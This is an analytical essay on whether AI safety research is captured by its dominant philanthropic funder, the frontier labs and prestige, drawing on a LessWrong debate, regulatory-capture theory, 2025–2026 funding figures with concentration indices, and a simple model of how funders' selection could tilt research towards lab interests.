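# How funders, frontier labs and prestige shape AI safety research

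## What does it mean to say that AI safety research is captured?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including by escaping human control. Technical work includes studying what a model computes internally, training it to pursue the aims its makers intended, and testing whether it can do dangerous things. Other work concerns law and policy. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do a large part of the research. Nonprofits, which depend heavily on a few philanthropic funders, do much of the rest. Critics, many of whom work in the field, say this arrangement skews the research towards what the labs want. They call this capture, meaning that those who study or check an industry come to serve its interests, whether or not anyone intends it.

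Four organisations come up repeatedly in the argument. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. METR is an outside evaluator that tests the labs' models and reviews their safety claims. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to get around them. MATS is a large training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

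A research group of this kind usually has little to sell, so it relies on grants. It writes a proposal, sometimes in response to a funder's published call, and a grantmaker decides whether to pay its salaries and computing bills for a fixed period. The group applies again before the money runs out. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), for example, traced Redwood's work on control to a single Coefficient grant of about $36.6 million. Academic journals play a small part in this system. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* described a "parallel universe for knowledge creation" in which young researchers train, find funding and publish their own papers without leaving the community. A group's prospects therefore depend unusually heavily on what a fairly small number of people think of it.

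### The exchange

*AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) appeared in November on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's internal debate takes place. Its author, Ryan Kidd, left quantum physics and became co-executive director of MATS (BlueDot Stories, *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*). Kidd argued that researchers and prolific writers get more status, better pay and more access to advisers than people who start and grow organisations. As a result, he argued, able people choose research and the field grows too slowly. He wanted it to grow ten- to a hundredfold in eight years, and asked funders to invite proposals for new organisations. He also declared an obvious conflict of interest, since he is a founder himself.

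Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, objected early in the thread that "we don't have the forces of the market on our side". In an ordinary industry, a founder with a poor grasp of the problem finds out when customers stay away. Habryka thought that founders in AI safety need their own way of telling whether they are making progress, because they get no such feedback from outside. He guessed that young people urged to found a safety organisation would mostly end up building "vaguely safety-adjacent" training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) and selling them to the labs.

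A later commenter turned this worry into a fuller argument. The commenter imagined a spectrum of founders. At one end are people who think of themselves as founders and want to lead an army of researchers against the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. (The comment has "funders" here, evidently a slip.) At the other end are "reluctant founders", researchers who see work that needs doing, cannot do it alone, and build a team for that reason. The argument concerns the army-builders, and with its steps separated it runs like this:

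1. An ordinary startup gets its decisive feedback from the market. A safety nonprofit does not.
2. The main signals a safety nonprofit gets instead come from funders, from the labs, and from "Bay Area prestige gradients", the directions in which esteem rises among AI people around San Francisco.
3. The labs largely set those prestige gradients. Most of the field's talent already works there, the work looks obviously important, and machine-learning researchers with no special interest in safety want the same jobs.
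4. Anyone who wants to build a very large organisation needs Open Philanthropy, because nobody else would pay for it.
5. Open Philanthropy's dominant outlook is closely related to Anthropic's.
6. Therefore founders who set out to build large organisations will probably do work that lab staff want, need or endorse, or that Open Philanthropy likes, or both.

The conclusion is narrower than the slogan that AI safety research is captured. It is a forecast about one type of founder, and the commenter was more optimistic about people roughly 70% of the way along the spectrum towards the research end. It also ends in an "and/or", so it covers groups that merely do what Open Philanthropy likes. Such a group serves the labs only if the funder and the labs have the same preferences, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that the funder thinks like Anthropic.

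The commenter added that a sceptic could turn the same argument on MATS, which spends scarce safety money on training people whom extremely rich companies then hire. MATS conceded that it is easy to "overfit on the most salient research agendas", especially where highly paid lab staff and nonprofit funders are closely connected. It tries to resist this by choosing some mentors for their differences and requiring people to declare conflicts of interest. With such practices in place, the MATS respondent expected the problem to shrink as the field grew. The commenter's reasoning implies the opposite, because growth makes a founder depend on the one funder able to pay for it.

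### Which steps are facts and which are causes

Some steps in the argument can be checked, at least in principle, by counting the funders able to support an organisation of a hundred people and the safety researchers on the labs' payrolls. But the commenter's phrase was "quality-weighted", and people who disagree about which research is good will weight the count differently. The claim about a single funder described 2025, and new donors could make it false without affecting the rest of the argument.

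The claim that Open Philanthropy shares Anthropic's outlook is also factual, but harder to establish. The commenter's evidence was that senior staff had until recently been heard saying that a job in a lab is often the best strategic choice. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described a career that fits this well, first leading the team that investigated the key beliefs behind the funder's choice of causes and then leaving to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejects the implication. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said in an interview reported by TNW. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that Anthropic had counted AI safety people among its closest allies for most of its history, but that prominent figures broke with it openly before its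 stock-market listing in November 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". This is evidence that the field can still criticise a lab, but it is weaker evidence about the commenter's actual target, since an individual can denounce Anthropic while large grantees go on choosing projects as before.

The causal steps are that prestige, money and lab demand change what people work on, and that the labs determine what is prestigious. In the same thread, a leader of Redwood offered some first-hand support, writing that status gradients in the community distort his motivations and "probably cause me to take worse actions". But he described being drawn to more novel intellectual work than would be best for Redwood. This is closer to Kidd's account, in which status favours researchers over founders, than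 to the commenter's, in which it favours the labs. Both gradients can exist at once, and another participant listed both writing for LessWrong and getting through Anthropic's hiring process as status ladders people climb. Still, testimony that status matters does not show which research topics it leads people to choose.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that what the labs want differs from what would make AI safe. If the two were the same, work that pleased the labs would be good work. Participants in the thread disagreed on this point when discussing the training environments that Habryka had predicted. One defended them, arguing that teaching models to lie less and to take fewer unasked-for actions makes truly malign behaviour easier to spot and gives researchers more time to use mostly well-behaved models for safety research. The objection was that most such environments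 would be labelled as safety work but would only make the products more helpful and supply more general training data. Both sides accept that the labs would buy the environments, but they disagree about whether a sale to a lab is a sign of useful work. Someone who thinks it usually is will find the charge of capture much less troubling.

### Where the idea comes from

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A common view at the time was that regulation exists to protect the public and serves industry only by mistake. Stigler analysed regulation as a trade in which governments offer an industry subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on rival products and fixed prices, and the industry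 offers politicians votes and money. A small group with a lot at stake will organise to get the rule it wants, but members of the public mostly won't, because each of them loses only a little. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. States tended to allow heavier loads if their farmers owned more trucks, or if railway hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways.

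Stigler's account of capture, in which an industry trades votes and money for favourable regulation, does not fit AI safety directly. METR and Redwood cannot license or fine a lab, but they might give it credibility, usable research, or an absence of awkward findings. Most of the money also comes from a foundation whose fortune began with Facebook, not from the labs. The LessWrong argument therefore relies on a shared outlook and the pull of prestige instead of votes and money. This is closer to what the legal scholar James Kwak, writing about bank regulators after the 2008 financial crisis, called cultural capture. Kwak suggested that regulators drift towards the views of people they identify with, look up to, or know socially, and that this can happen without a bribe or the promise of a job.

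### Influence, selection and agreement

People who use the word "captured" about AI safety can mean quite different things, and they need different evidence.

Capture could mean that a lab or funder deliberately uses money or access to get the research it wants, for instance by declining to renew a grant after a critical paper or by insisting on changes before publication. Such conduct tends to leave evidence in contracts, emails and the memories of former staff. The commenter did not allege this, so a funder cannot rebut the commenter's claim by showing that it has never pressured a grantee.

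Selection can have a similar effect without anyone pressuring researchers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 groups in a field do research that labs find useful and another 50 do research that labs would prefer nobody did. A funder judges each proposal honestly, but its view of what is promising is slightly closer to the labs' view, so it renews 80% of the first kind of group each round and 60% of the second. After three rounds, about 26 of the groups that labs find useful remain, along with about 11 of the others. The share of groups doing work that labs find useful has risen from half to about 70%, even though no researcher has changed their mind or received an instruction.

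A dispute over MATS shows how hard such a process is to judge from outside. A critic in the thread claimed that the programme had dropped nearly all the mentors working on the real technical problems and replaced them with people working on easy ones. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, that a committee of experts had informed the decision, and that choosing such a committee "necessarily entails some bias". The critic then softened considerably, calling MATS the most impressively run organisation he had come across, and attributed the remaining disagreement to things he thinks most of the field gets wrong. Nobody involved was protecting a lab, and the committee of respected people favoured research that their peers also respect. That could happen either because the field's taste had drifted towards the labs or because the committee was right.

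Applicants can produce the same effect by guessing what a funder wants. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Open Philanthropy staff member lukeprog reported encountering more and more misconceptions about what the organisation's AI grantmaking does and doesn't fund, and why. If applicants shape proposals around what they believe a funder dislikes, they will do so even when that belief is mistaken.

Funders, labs and researchers may also simply agree with each other. Nolan reported that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. According to TNW, Coefficient's founders and early staff were sympathetic to the same movement. Some of this shared outlook may well predate the grants. If a funder, a grantee and a lab's founders all concluded years ago that careful people should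 build frontier AI and study it from close up, then a grantee whose research suits the lab may only be doing what it would have done anyway. This is a much milder charge, and some would say it is no charge at all. It is still a danger, because if the shared belief is wrong and nearly everyone in the field holds it, few people have a reason to find out.

In principle, adding a second large funder with different views would help to distinguish selection from agreement. If selection has been at work, a different mix of groups should appear within a few years, including some whose founders had previously given up or never applied. If people simply agree, most will take the new money and continue with the same projects.

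### A test of capacity

A critic within effective altruism proposed a stricter criterion in 2026. A group becomes captured, the critic argued, when its dependence on a funder makes it less able to produce findings that would threaten the funder's interests, even if it has no such findings to report. The critic compared this to a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates its drugs. The drugs may be good and the scientists honest, but the arrangement is still a problem because it makes the institute less able to report that a drug does not work.

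This gives a reasonably clean way to separate capture from a donor funding what it believes in. Nearly all philanthropy is the latter. A donor who thinks malaria nets save lives pays for nets, and probably for studies of nets by people who agree. But because the donor does not sell nets, a study showing that they fail would be disappointing but useful, since the donor could move the money to something better. The problem arises when the funder stands to lose from the answer, so the source of the money matters a great deal in AI safety. A grant from a fortune in Anthropic shares raises the problem directly, while one from a Facebook fortune raises it only to the extent that the donor also holds a stake in a lab or has tied its reputation to the view that the labs are worth helping.

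Capacity is hard to observe, however. An evaluator that publishes something damaging to a lab and still gets its next grant clearly had the capacity at that moment. If it publishes nothing of the sort, there may have been nothing to find, or it may have lost the ability to report it, and its publications alone don't show which. Someone applying the test to METR or Redwood therefore also has to look at how many months the group could survive without its largest funder, whether a lab can veto or delay a report, and what happened to others who published something unwelcome.

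## How much of the money comes from a few funders?

A research group can more easily risk annoying its largest funder if others would pay for the same work, but AI safety has few funders. Manifund, a platform where people post grant applications publicly, lists thirteen in its running digest, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The table gives Manifund's estimates of their AI safety giving as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

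| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Directs money from Good Ventures and other donors | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit working on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems | 30 | 100 |
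| Astralis Foundation | British pooled fund that takes no money from major AI companies | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Runs grant rounds for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Dustin Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grantmaking platform that Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
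| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that began granting at scale in 2026 | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund backed by the investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Open platform for small public grants | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

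### Checking the figures

Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 is the best documented. Manifund added up two public grant lists, $324.3 million from a fund for AI work and $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. The $1 billion figure for 2026 began as a forecast for AI and biosecurity together, in a Coefficient job posting. By September, Coefficient expected to commit more than that to its AI work alone.

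The Longview figures are less certain. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated about $350 million for 2026 by doubling the half-year increase in the running total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million to $266 million. Manifund now uses $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Much of this is money that Longview advises others to give. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page, the fund paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months.

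The OpenAI Foundation's entry is largely a guess. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that the foundation's 2025 giving went to 208 community groups for things like job training and AI literacy, so Manifund counts none of it as AI safety. In June 2026 OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, announced that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. But Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes the programme as covering engineered pandemics, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients.

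Some of the smaller entries are too high. Macroscopic's $100 million is the maximum for all its causes, including animal welfare, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of that year's round at 86%. Manifund's figures for funding from AISTOF also conflict. Its bulletin forecasts $40 million in 2026, based on private communications, while its grants database lists $25 million.

### Measuring the concentration

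Coefficient's share of the total is 409/566, or about 72%, in 2025 and 1,000/1,852, or about 54%, in 2026. A single share doesn't show how the rest is divided, so economists who study competition often use the Herfindahl index, which here is the sum of the squares of each funder's percentage share. A field with one funder scores 10,000, and a field with ten equal funders scores 10 × 10², or 1,000.

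The index is around 5,400 for 2025. Coefficient's 72.2% share contributes about 5,218 of that, Longview's 10.6% contributes 112, SFF's 6.2% contributes 38, Macroscopic's 5.3% contributes 28, and all the others together contribute about 11. For 2026 the index is roughly 3,300, with 2,916 from Coefficient, 182 from the OpenAI Foundation, 117 from Longview, 29 each from Macroscopic and Astralis, and about 25 from the rest.

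Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score. By this measure the field had the equivalent of 1.9 funders in 2025 and has about three in 2026. American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the field is well above that threshold in both years.

These values are rough, but changing the doubtful inputs does not alter the general picture:

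| Assumption | Coefficient's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Manifund's figures | 72% | 5,400 |
| 2025, with Coefficient's own total of $351M | 69% | 5,000 |
| 2026, Manifund's figures | 54% | 3,300 |
| 2026, with Longview at July's $350M | 50% | 3,000 |
| 2026, leaving out the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 4,200 |

Some money is also counted twice because funders give each other grants, and this is harder to quantify. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and a grants list from Open Philanthropy shows about $16 million in general support for Longview in October 2024. Double counting inflates the total and makes Coefficient's share look too small, though Manifund doubts that the effect is large.

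Grants missing from the public record could raise or lower the share. Coefficient's database omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Astralis paid out more than $30 million in its first 18 months but has no 2025 entry.

A more serious limitation is that the totals combine policy, advocacy, training and research. The claim of capture is mainly about research, and Coefficient's share of research money alone could be higher or lower than its share of the whole. A grant's date also doesn't show when a group will spend the money. Redwood reported $10 million in revenue for 2023 and $22,060 for 2024, according to the newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, yet it spent $2.9 million in 2024. The timing of a few large grants can therefore change funders' shares a lot in a single year.

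### Whose money, and whose decision?

The calculation treats each row of the table as a separate funder, but some rows share a donor. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and is also a backer of Lightcone Commons. Adding his SFF money to Coefficient's brings the 2026 share to about 56%.

Coefficient's share of the funding overstates Good Ventures' contribution, because Coefficient also directs other donors' money. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion Coefficient directed across all causes in 2025. If they also supplied about a fifth of its AI grants, Good Ventures would have provided about 58% of the field's money that year, while Coefficient directed 72%.

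The number of people who decide where the money goes probably affects the direction of research more than the number of donors does. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, described most of the available capital as waiting on "a tiny number of grant and investment advisors". According to the post, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would likely move more than $30 million in their first year, while SFF recommended about $34 million in all of 2025. New donors who rely on the same advisers would diversify the field's sources of money but do little to widen the range of opinions about what to fund.

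### Why lower figures circulate

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* put Coefficient's giving to AI safety research since 2017 at about $336 million, or 30 to 40% of all tracked funding. The essay later gives the same figure as Coefficient's total for all causes since 2011. That cannot be right, because *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) put that total at $7 billion. The $336 million figure matches a count of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants up to about 2023 and is badly out of date. Coefficient committed $352 million to its AI work in August 2026 alone.

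A wider definition of the field could produce the 30 to 40% figure. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropy for climate, at $9–15 billion, was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety in 2024. By that estimate, AI safety received $450–750 million, and Coefficient's $168 million was 22 to 37% of it. Other donors would then have given $282–582 million. If they gave the same amount in 2025, Coefficient's $351 million would have been 38 to 55% of that year's total.

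Those shares are well below 72%. The difference comes from the estimates of what other donors gave, and Manifund found only $157 million from them in 2025. Coefficient may have counted more kinds of work as AI safety. The comparison with climate is also loose, and the $168 million may leave out policy grants, which would make the share too low. The higher figure is probably more accurate for the nonprofits in this dispute, because Manifund listed funders that such groups could plausibly approach.

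### Governments and the labs

Government grants are small by comparison, and some include private money. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, runs a fund for outside research called the Alignment Project, worth over £27 million. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF among the project's backers, but nobody has published how much each contributes. In the United States, a joint defence and science programme called AI Forge offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control. An earlier National Science Foundation programme, worth $10.9 million, was a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Britain's bigger contribution is the institute itself. The government launched its predecessor in 2023 with £100 million, but much of that money pays for the state's own staff and computing.

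The labs also pay for some outside work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropists, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* put its size at just over $10 million. The chipmaker NVIDIA made a far larger corporate gift in October 2026, when it committed computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

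The largest gap in the accounts is the labs' spending on their own safety research. Zaremba described AI companies as investing "substantial resources in model safety", but there is no reliable total. In 2023 an outside estimate based on headcounts and salaries put the combined spending of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. The labs have grown enormously since then. Assuming a safety researcher costs a lab $1 million a year in pay, computing and overheads, the labs would have needed about 570 of them between them to match Manifund's total for 2025, and would need about 1,850 to match the 2026 total. The labs quite possibly outspent philanthropy in 2025, but this is less clear for 2026. The answer also depends on whether work to stop a chatbot giving harmful answers counts as safety research or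 as ordinary product development.

If we include this lab spending and assume it was $500 million, Coefficient's 2025 share falls from 72% to 38%, which is within the range *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gave. But the lower share would offer little reassurance to anyone worried about the labs' influence, because the added money would come from the labs themselves.

### How one funder came to dominate

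Berger told Smith that Open Philanthropy became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, when the subject seemed "a lot weirder", because even a low probability of a very large outcome justified attention. For several years it was a large funder but not the only one. In 2023 it gave roughly $46 million to AI safety, while SFF gave $33 million across all its causes.

The FTX Future Fund, financed by the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another large donor for part of 2022. It opened in February and had given about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund closed, and bankruptcy proceedings required recipients to return many of the later grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* treats the $32 million as an annual loss, but the fund gave that amount in about half a year, so the annual loss was probably greater. The fund closed before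 it was clear whether a second large funder would have changed the field's agenda.

The collapse removed a rival funder, but most of today's concentration comes from Coefficient's later growth. Its giving to technical safety, security and field-building doubled between 2024 and 2025, while SFF's total fell from $41 million to $35 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, once an important source of small grants, shrank from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026.

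In 2026, giving by other funders grew faster than Coefficient's. On Manifund's figures, it rises from $157 million in 2025 to $852 million in 2026. More than half of the increase comes from the OpenAI Foundation, Astralis and Lightcone Commons, for which Manifund lists no 2025 giving. Money pledged by Anthropic's founders and staff could change the funders' shares much more.

### What concentration means for a group seeking money

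In an ordinary market, a high Herfindahl index suggests that a seller may be able to raise prices because buyers have nowhere else to go. In AI safety, the comparable worry is that a group that loses Coefficient's support has nowhere else to apply. The index is only indirect evidence of this. It doesn't measure what the funders want, so three funders with identical views score the same as three who disagree about everything. It can also fall for reasons that would not reassure a critic. Without the OpenAI Foundation, the 2026 index would be about 4,200 instead of 3,300, so much of the apparent improvement comes from a foundation whose wealth depends on a frontier lab.

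A more relevant measure is how much each organisation depends on a single funder. A December 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, described groups that often got 80% of their money from Good Ventures and called this "an extreme degree of centralisation". Some groups have since become less dependent on one funder. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its main supporters included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF.

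The LessWrong commenter's claim that anyone building a very large organisation needs Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) holds up fairly well, even with the new funders of 2026, because few other funders offer large enough grants. A nonprofit that employs 100 people at $300,000 each, including overheads, needs $30 million a year. That is almost half of everything SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, where the average grant was about $550,000. Macroscopic's grants go up to $15 million, while Coefficient has invited founders to ask for as much as $200 million or more. Longview's donors or the OpenAI Foundation could perhaps pay on that scale, but Longview has no open call for proposals and the foundation has no application route for AI safety work.

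A researcher who wants $50,000 for a project can apply to several funders, including Manifund, BlueDot, the Transformative AI Fund and the GTR fund. SFF also has around 40 people who can each approve quick grants from budgets of $400,000 to $500,000.

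## How does feedback from funders and labs differ from feedback from customers?

Having several funders to apply to does not help a researcher find out whether the work is any good, because none of those funders will use it. A company whose customers use what they buy learns much sooner whether its product is good.

When a small company sells software for finding security flaws in code, the client who pays for it also uses it, judges it and can leave. An engineer at a client firm might buy the software, run it that afternoon and notice that it missed an obvious bug. The engineer can complain and, if no fix comes, cancel at the end of the month. The company's income then falls, so the founders ask what went wrong, and they either improve the software or eventually run out of money. With 50 clients on monthly contracts, the company gets 600 decisions a year about whether its software is worth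 renewing.

The people who pay for a safety nonprofit's work are usually different from the people it is meant to benefit. Suppose a group gets a one-year grant to develop a way to detect when a model is lying. It publishes a paper, and at renewal time the grantmaker reads it and asks a few experts for their opinion. If the method one day prevents a catastrophe, it will benefit members of the public who have probably never heard of the group. They never paid for the work, so they can't withdraw their money if it is poor. The grantmaker, who has not used the method, judges the work about once a year, or less often under a multi-year grant.

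Waiting for results would not help the grantmaker much either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe in a given year is 10%, and that a research programme lowers it to 9.9% if it works. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 90.1% if the programme works and 90% if it doesn't, so seeing such a year should raise a funder's confidence that it works from 50% to about 50.03%. By contrast, if clients renew a good product 95% of the time and a poor one 60% of the time, ten renewals in a row should raise an investor's confidence that the product is good from 50% to about 99%.

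This is what it means in practice for the field to lack "the forces of the market", as Habryka put it. A MATS mentor warned similarly in the *AI safety undervalues founders* thread that people who start safety organisations face very hard questions and "often won't get clear feedback from reality" when they answer them wrongly. Habryka's remedy was to back founders who had already shown good strategic judgement by writing and publishing, or who had spent a substantial period under a mentor who had. That probably screens out people who have never thought about the problem. But the readers who judge such writing mostly belong to the same community as the grantmakers and their advisers, so the remedy adds more expert judgement rather than the feedback a company would get from its users.

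### Why donors pay for work they cannot inspect

Charities had this problem long before AI safety did, and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann built a theory of nonprofits around it in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a law review article from 2025, still treats his theory as the leading economic account of why nonprofits exist. Hansmann called the problem "contract failure", meaning that buyers cannot tell whether they got what they paid for. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of famine relief, where a donor pays for food that a stranger in another country will eat. A company could deliver half the food and keep the difference without the donor knowing. A nonprofit may not distribute profits to the people who control it, so they have less to gain from cheating.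 Donors accept this restriction as a partial substitute for checking that the food arrived.

AI safety fits the theory well, since its donors cannot see the result either. But a ban on distributing profits only deals with dishonesty. A research group can spend every dollar as promised and still devote ten years to a method that fails on more capable models, because it lacks feedback as direct as relief workers get from seeing whether people are eating.

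Some legal scholars doubt that the ban prevents even dishonesty. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that managers who cannot take home profits can still benefit from doing a worse job, because it takes less effort. Research groups are probably tempted less often by idleness than by interesting questions, a preference the Redwood leader admitted to. An older reply to Hansmann, *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, separates nonprofits that exist to satisfy donors from those that exist to satisfy customers, and limits contract failure to donors. A safety group that lives on grants clearly belongs to the first kind. Its survival depends on what its donors believe good research looks like, and they need some evidence for that belief.

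### Why a funder might look to the labs

The labs can supply some of that evidence. Their staff may try a group's method on their own models, give its researchers early access to a new one, propose a joint paper or offer someone a job. These responses can come within months, and funders can see them. Use by labs is nearly the whole purpose of some projects, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, which protect nobody unless someone runs them. A grantmaker who cannot judge a technical proposal directly can reasonably ask whether anyone at a lab wants the result.

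A lab may want research because it makes AI safer, because it makes the product better or cheaper, or because it improves the lab's reputation. A technique that stops a model from ignoring instructions could do all three. Strong evidence that nobody can make a planned model safe would be extremely valuable to the public, but a lab would have little commercial reason to ask for it. So a funder who treats lab interest as a sign of quality will give some weight to commercial usefulness without intending to.

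### A worked example

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. All of its numbers are illustrative. Let V be the true safety value of a project and L its usefulness to the labs. Across all proposals, each follows a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two are independent, so a project's usefulness to labs says nothing about its safety value. Funders see neither directly. They form an overall impression,

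S = 0.5V + L + noise,

where the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, and they fund the tenth of proposals with the highest S.

The variances add, so S has a variance of 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Its correlation with V is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, and its correlation with L is 1/1.5 = 2/3. In any normal distribution, the top tenth lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, a figure that animal breeders call the selection intensity. Multiplying it by each correlation gives the averages for the funded projects:

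- V: 1.755 × 1/3 ≈ 0.59
- L: 1.755 × 2/3 ≈ 1.17

So the funders do considerably better than a lottery, which would give an average V of 0, but they get only a third of the 1.755 they would get by seeing V perfectly. Their portfolio also leans twice as far towards the labs' needs as towards safety. About 93% of the funded projects are more useful to labs than the average proposal, while about 73% have more safety value than average. An outsider could easily infer that the funders favoured the labs, though in the model the funders are only trying to pick good projects.

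Changing the assumptions gives the following averages for the funded tenth:

| Assumption | Average V | Average L |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| No noise in the funders' impression | 0.78 | 1.57 |
| V counts as much as L (S = V + L + noise) | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| V and L have a correlation of 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| V and L have a correlation of −0.5 | 0 | 0.99 |

When a funder hires more reviewers who all look for the same things, the effect is roughly the same as removing the noise. The funded projects get better, but the tilt towards the labs stays at two to one unless the funder can judge V itself more accurately.

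The last two rows show what happens when what the labs want is correlated with what would make AI safe. With a correlation of 0.5, the funders do almost twice as well on safety as in the original example. With a correlation of −0.5, their weak preference for V exactly cancels the harm they do by favouring L, so they do no better on safety than if they chose at random. Nobody has measured this correlation, or the weights that real funders give to V and L.

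### When applicants adapt to the signal

The example holds proposals fixed, but real applicants shape theirs to suit funders. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose some applicants get better at writing proposals, and this skill adds another independent term to S with a standard deviation of 1. The average V of the funded projects then falls from 0.59 to 0.49, although nobody's research has got worse.

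Habryka and Kidd argued about a real case of this in the thread. Kidd had written that if growth brought in weaker candidates, programmes could keep their standards high. Habryka replied that the people a programme wants to filter out will work to get past the filter, which makes every way of judging applicants less reliable. Kidd answered that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, while mentors' ratings of participants and participants' scores on a coding test had consistently risen.

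Habryka was not persuaded. He pointed out that more competition for places would lead people to game the selection, so a falling acceptance rate cannot show that the selection still works. He guessed that ratings had risen because more of the mentors now wanted machine-learning skill and little else. Kidd largely accepted that description of the mentors but considered it "a feature, not a bug". He and Habryka roughly agreed on what the ratings measured but disagreed about whether it was the right thing to measure. Someone who had attended the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had probably dropped slightly, but also remembered more very incompetent people in the fourth. Kidd suggested following the graduates of several training programmes over time, which would be better evidence than either he or Habryka had.

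Another mentor described a milder version of the problem. Participants' careers benefit most from projects that are easy to show to others, even when mentors want them to spend their time thinking. For a recent cohort, this mentor picked people who seemed happy to think for the whole period without producing much.

Founders who seek advice can run into the same difficulty. One participant argued that incubators, funders' calls for proposals and repeated feedback on a pitch all lead founders back to what the field already believes, so they start a fifth evaluation company. Problems are usually neglected because people haven't noticed them, so asking those people won't reveal them. Kidd replied that many funders and founders have lists of things they wish someone would build, and that another evaluation company would be welcome anyway.

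### Companies with paying customers

If safety groups drift because nobody buys their work, an obvious remedy is to sell it. Mawby and Landes (2026) argue for this in *AI Safety Needs Startups*. They call revenue "a reality check" and contrast companies with research groups, which can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers of a thesis. When nobody buys from a company, its founders know it has failed, and others can learn from the failure. Both have a stake in the argument, since Mawby is building an AI safety company and Landes works at BlueDot, which runs an incubator for such founders.

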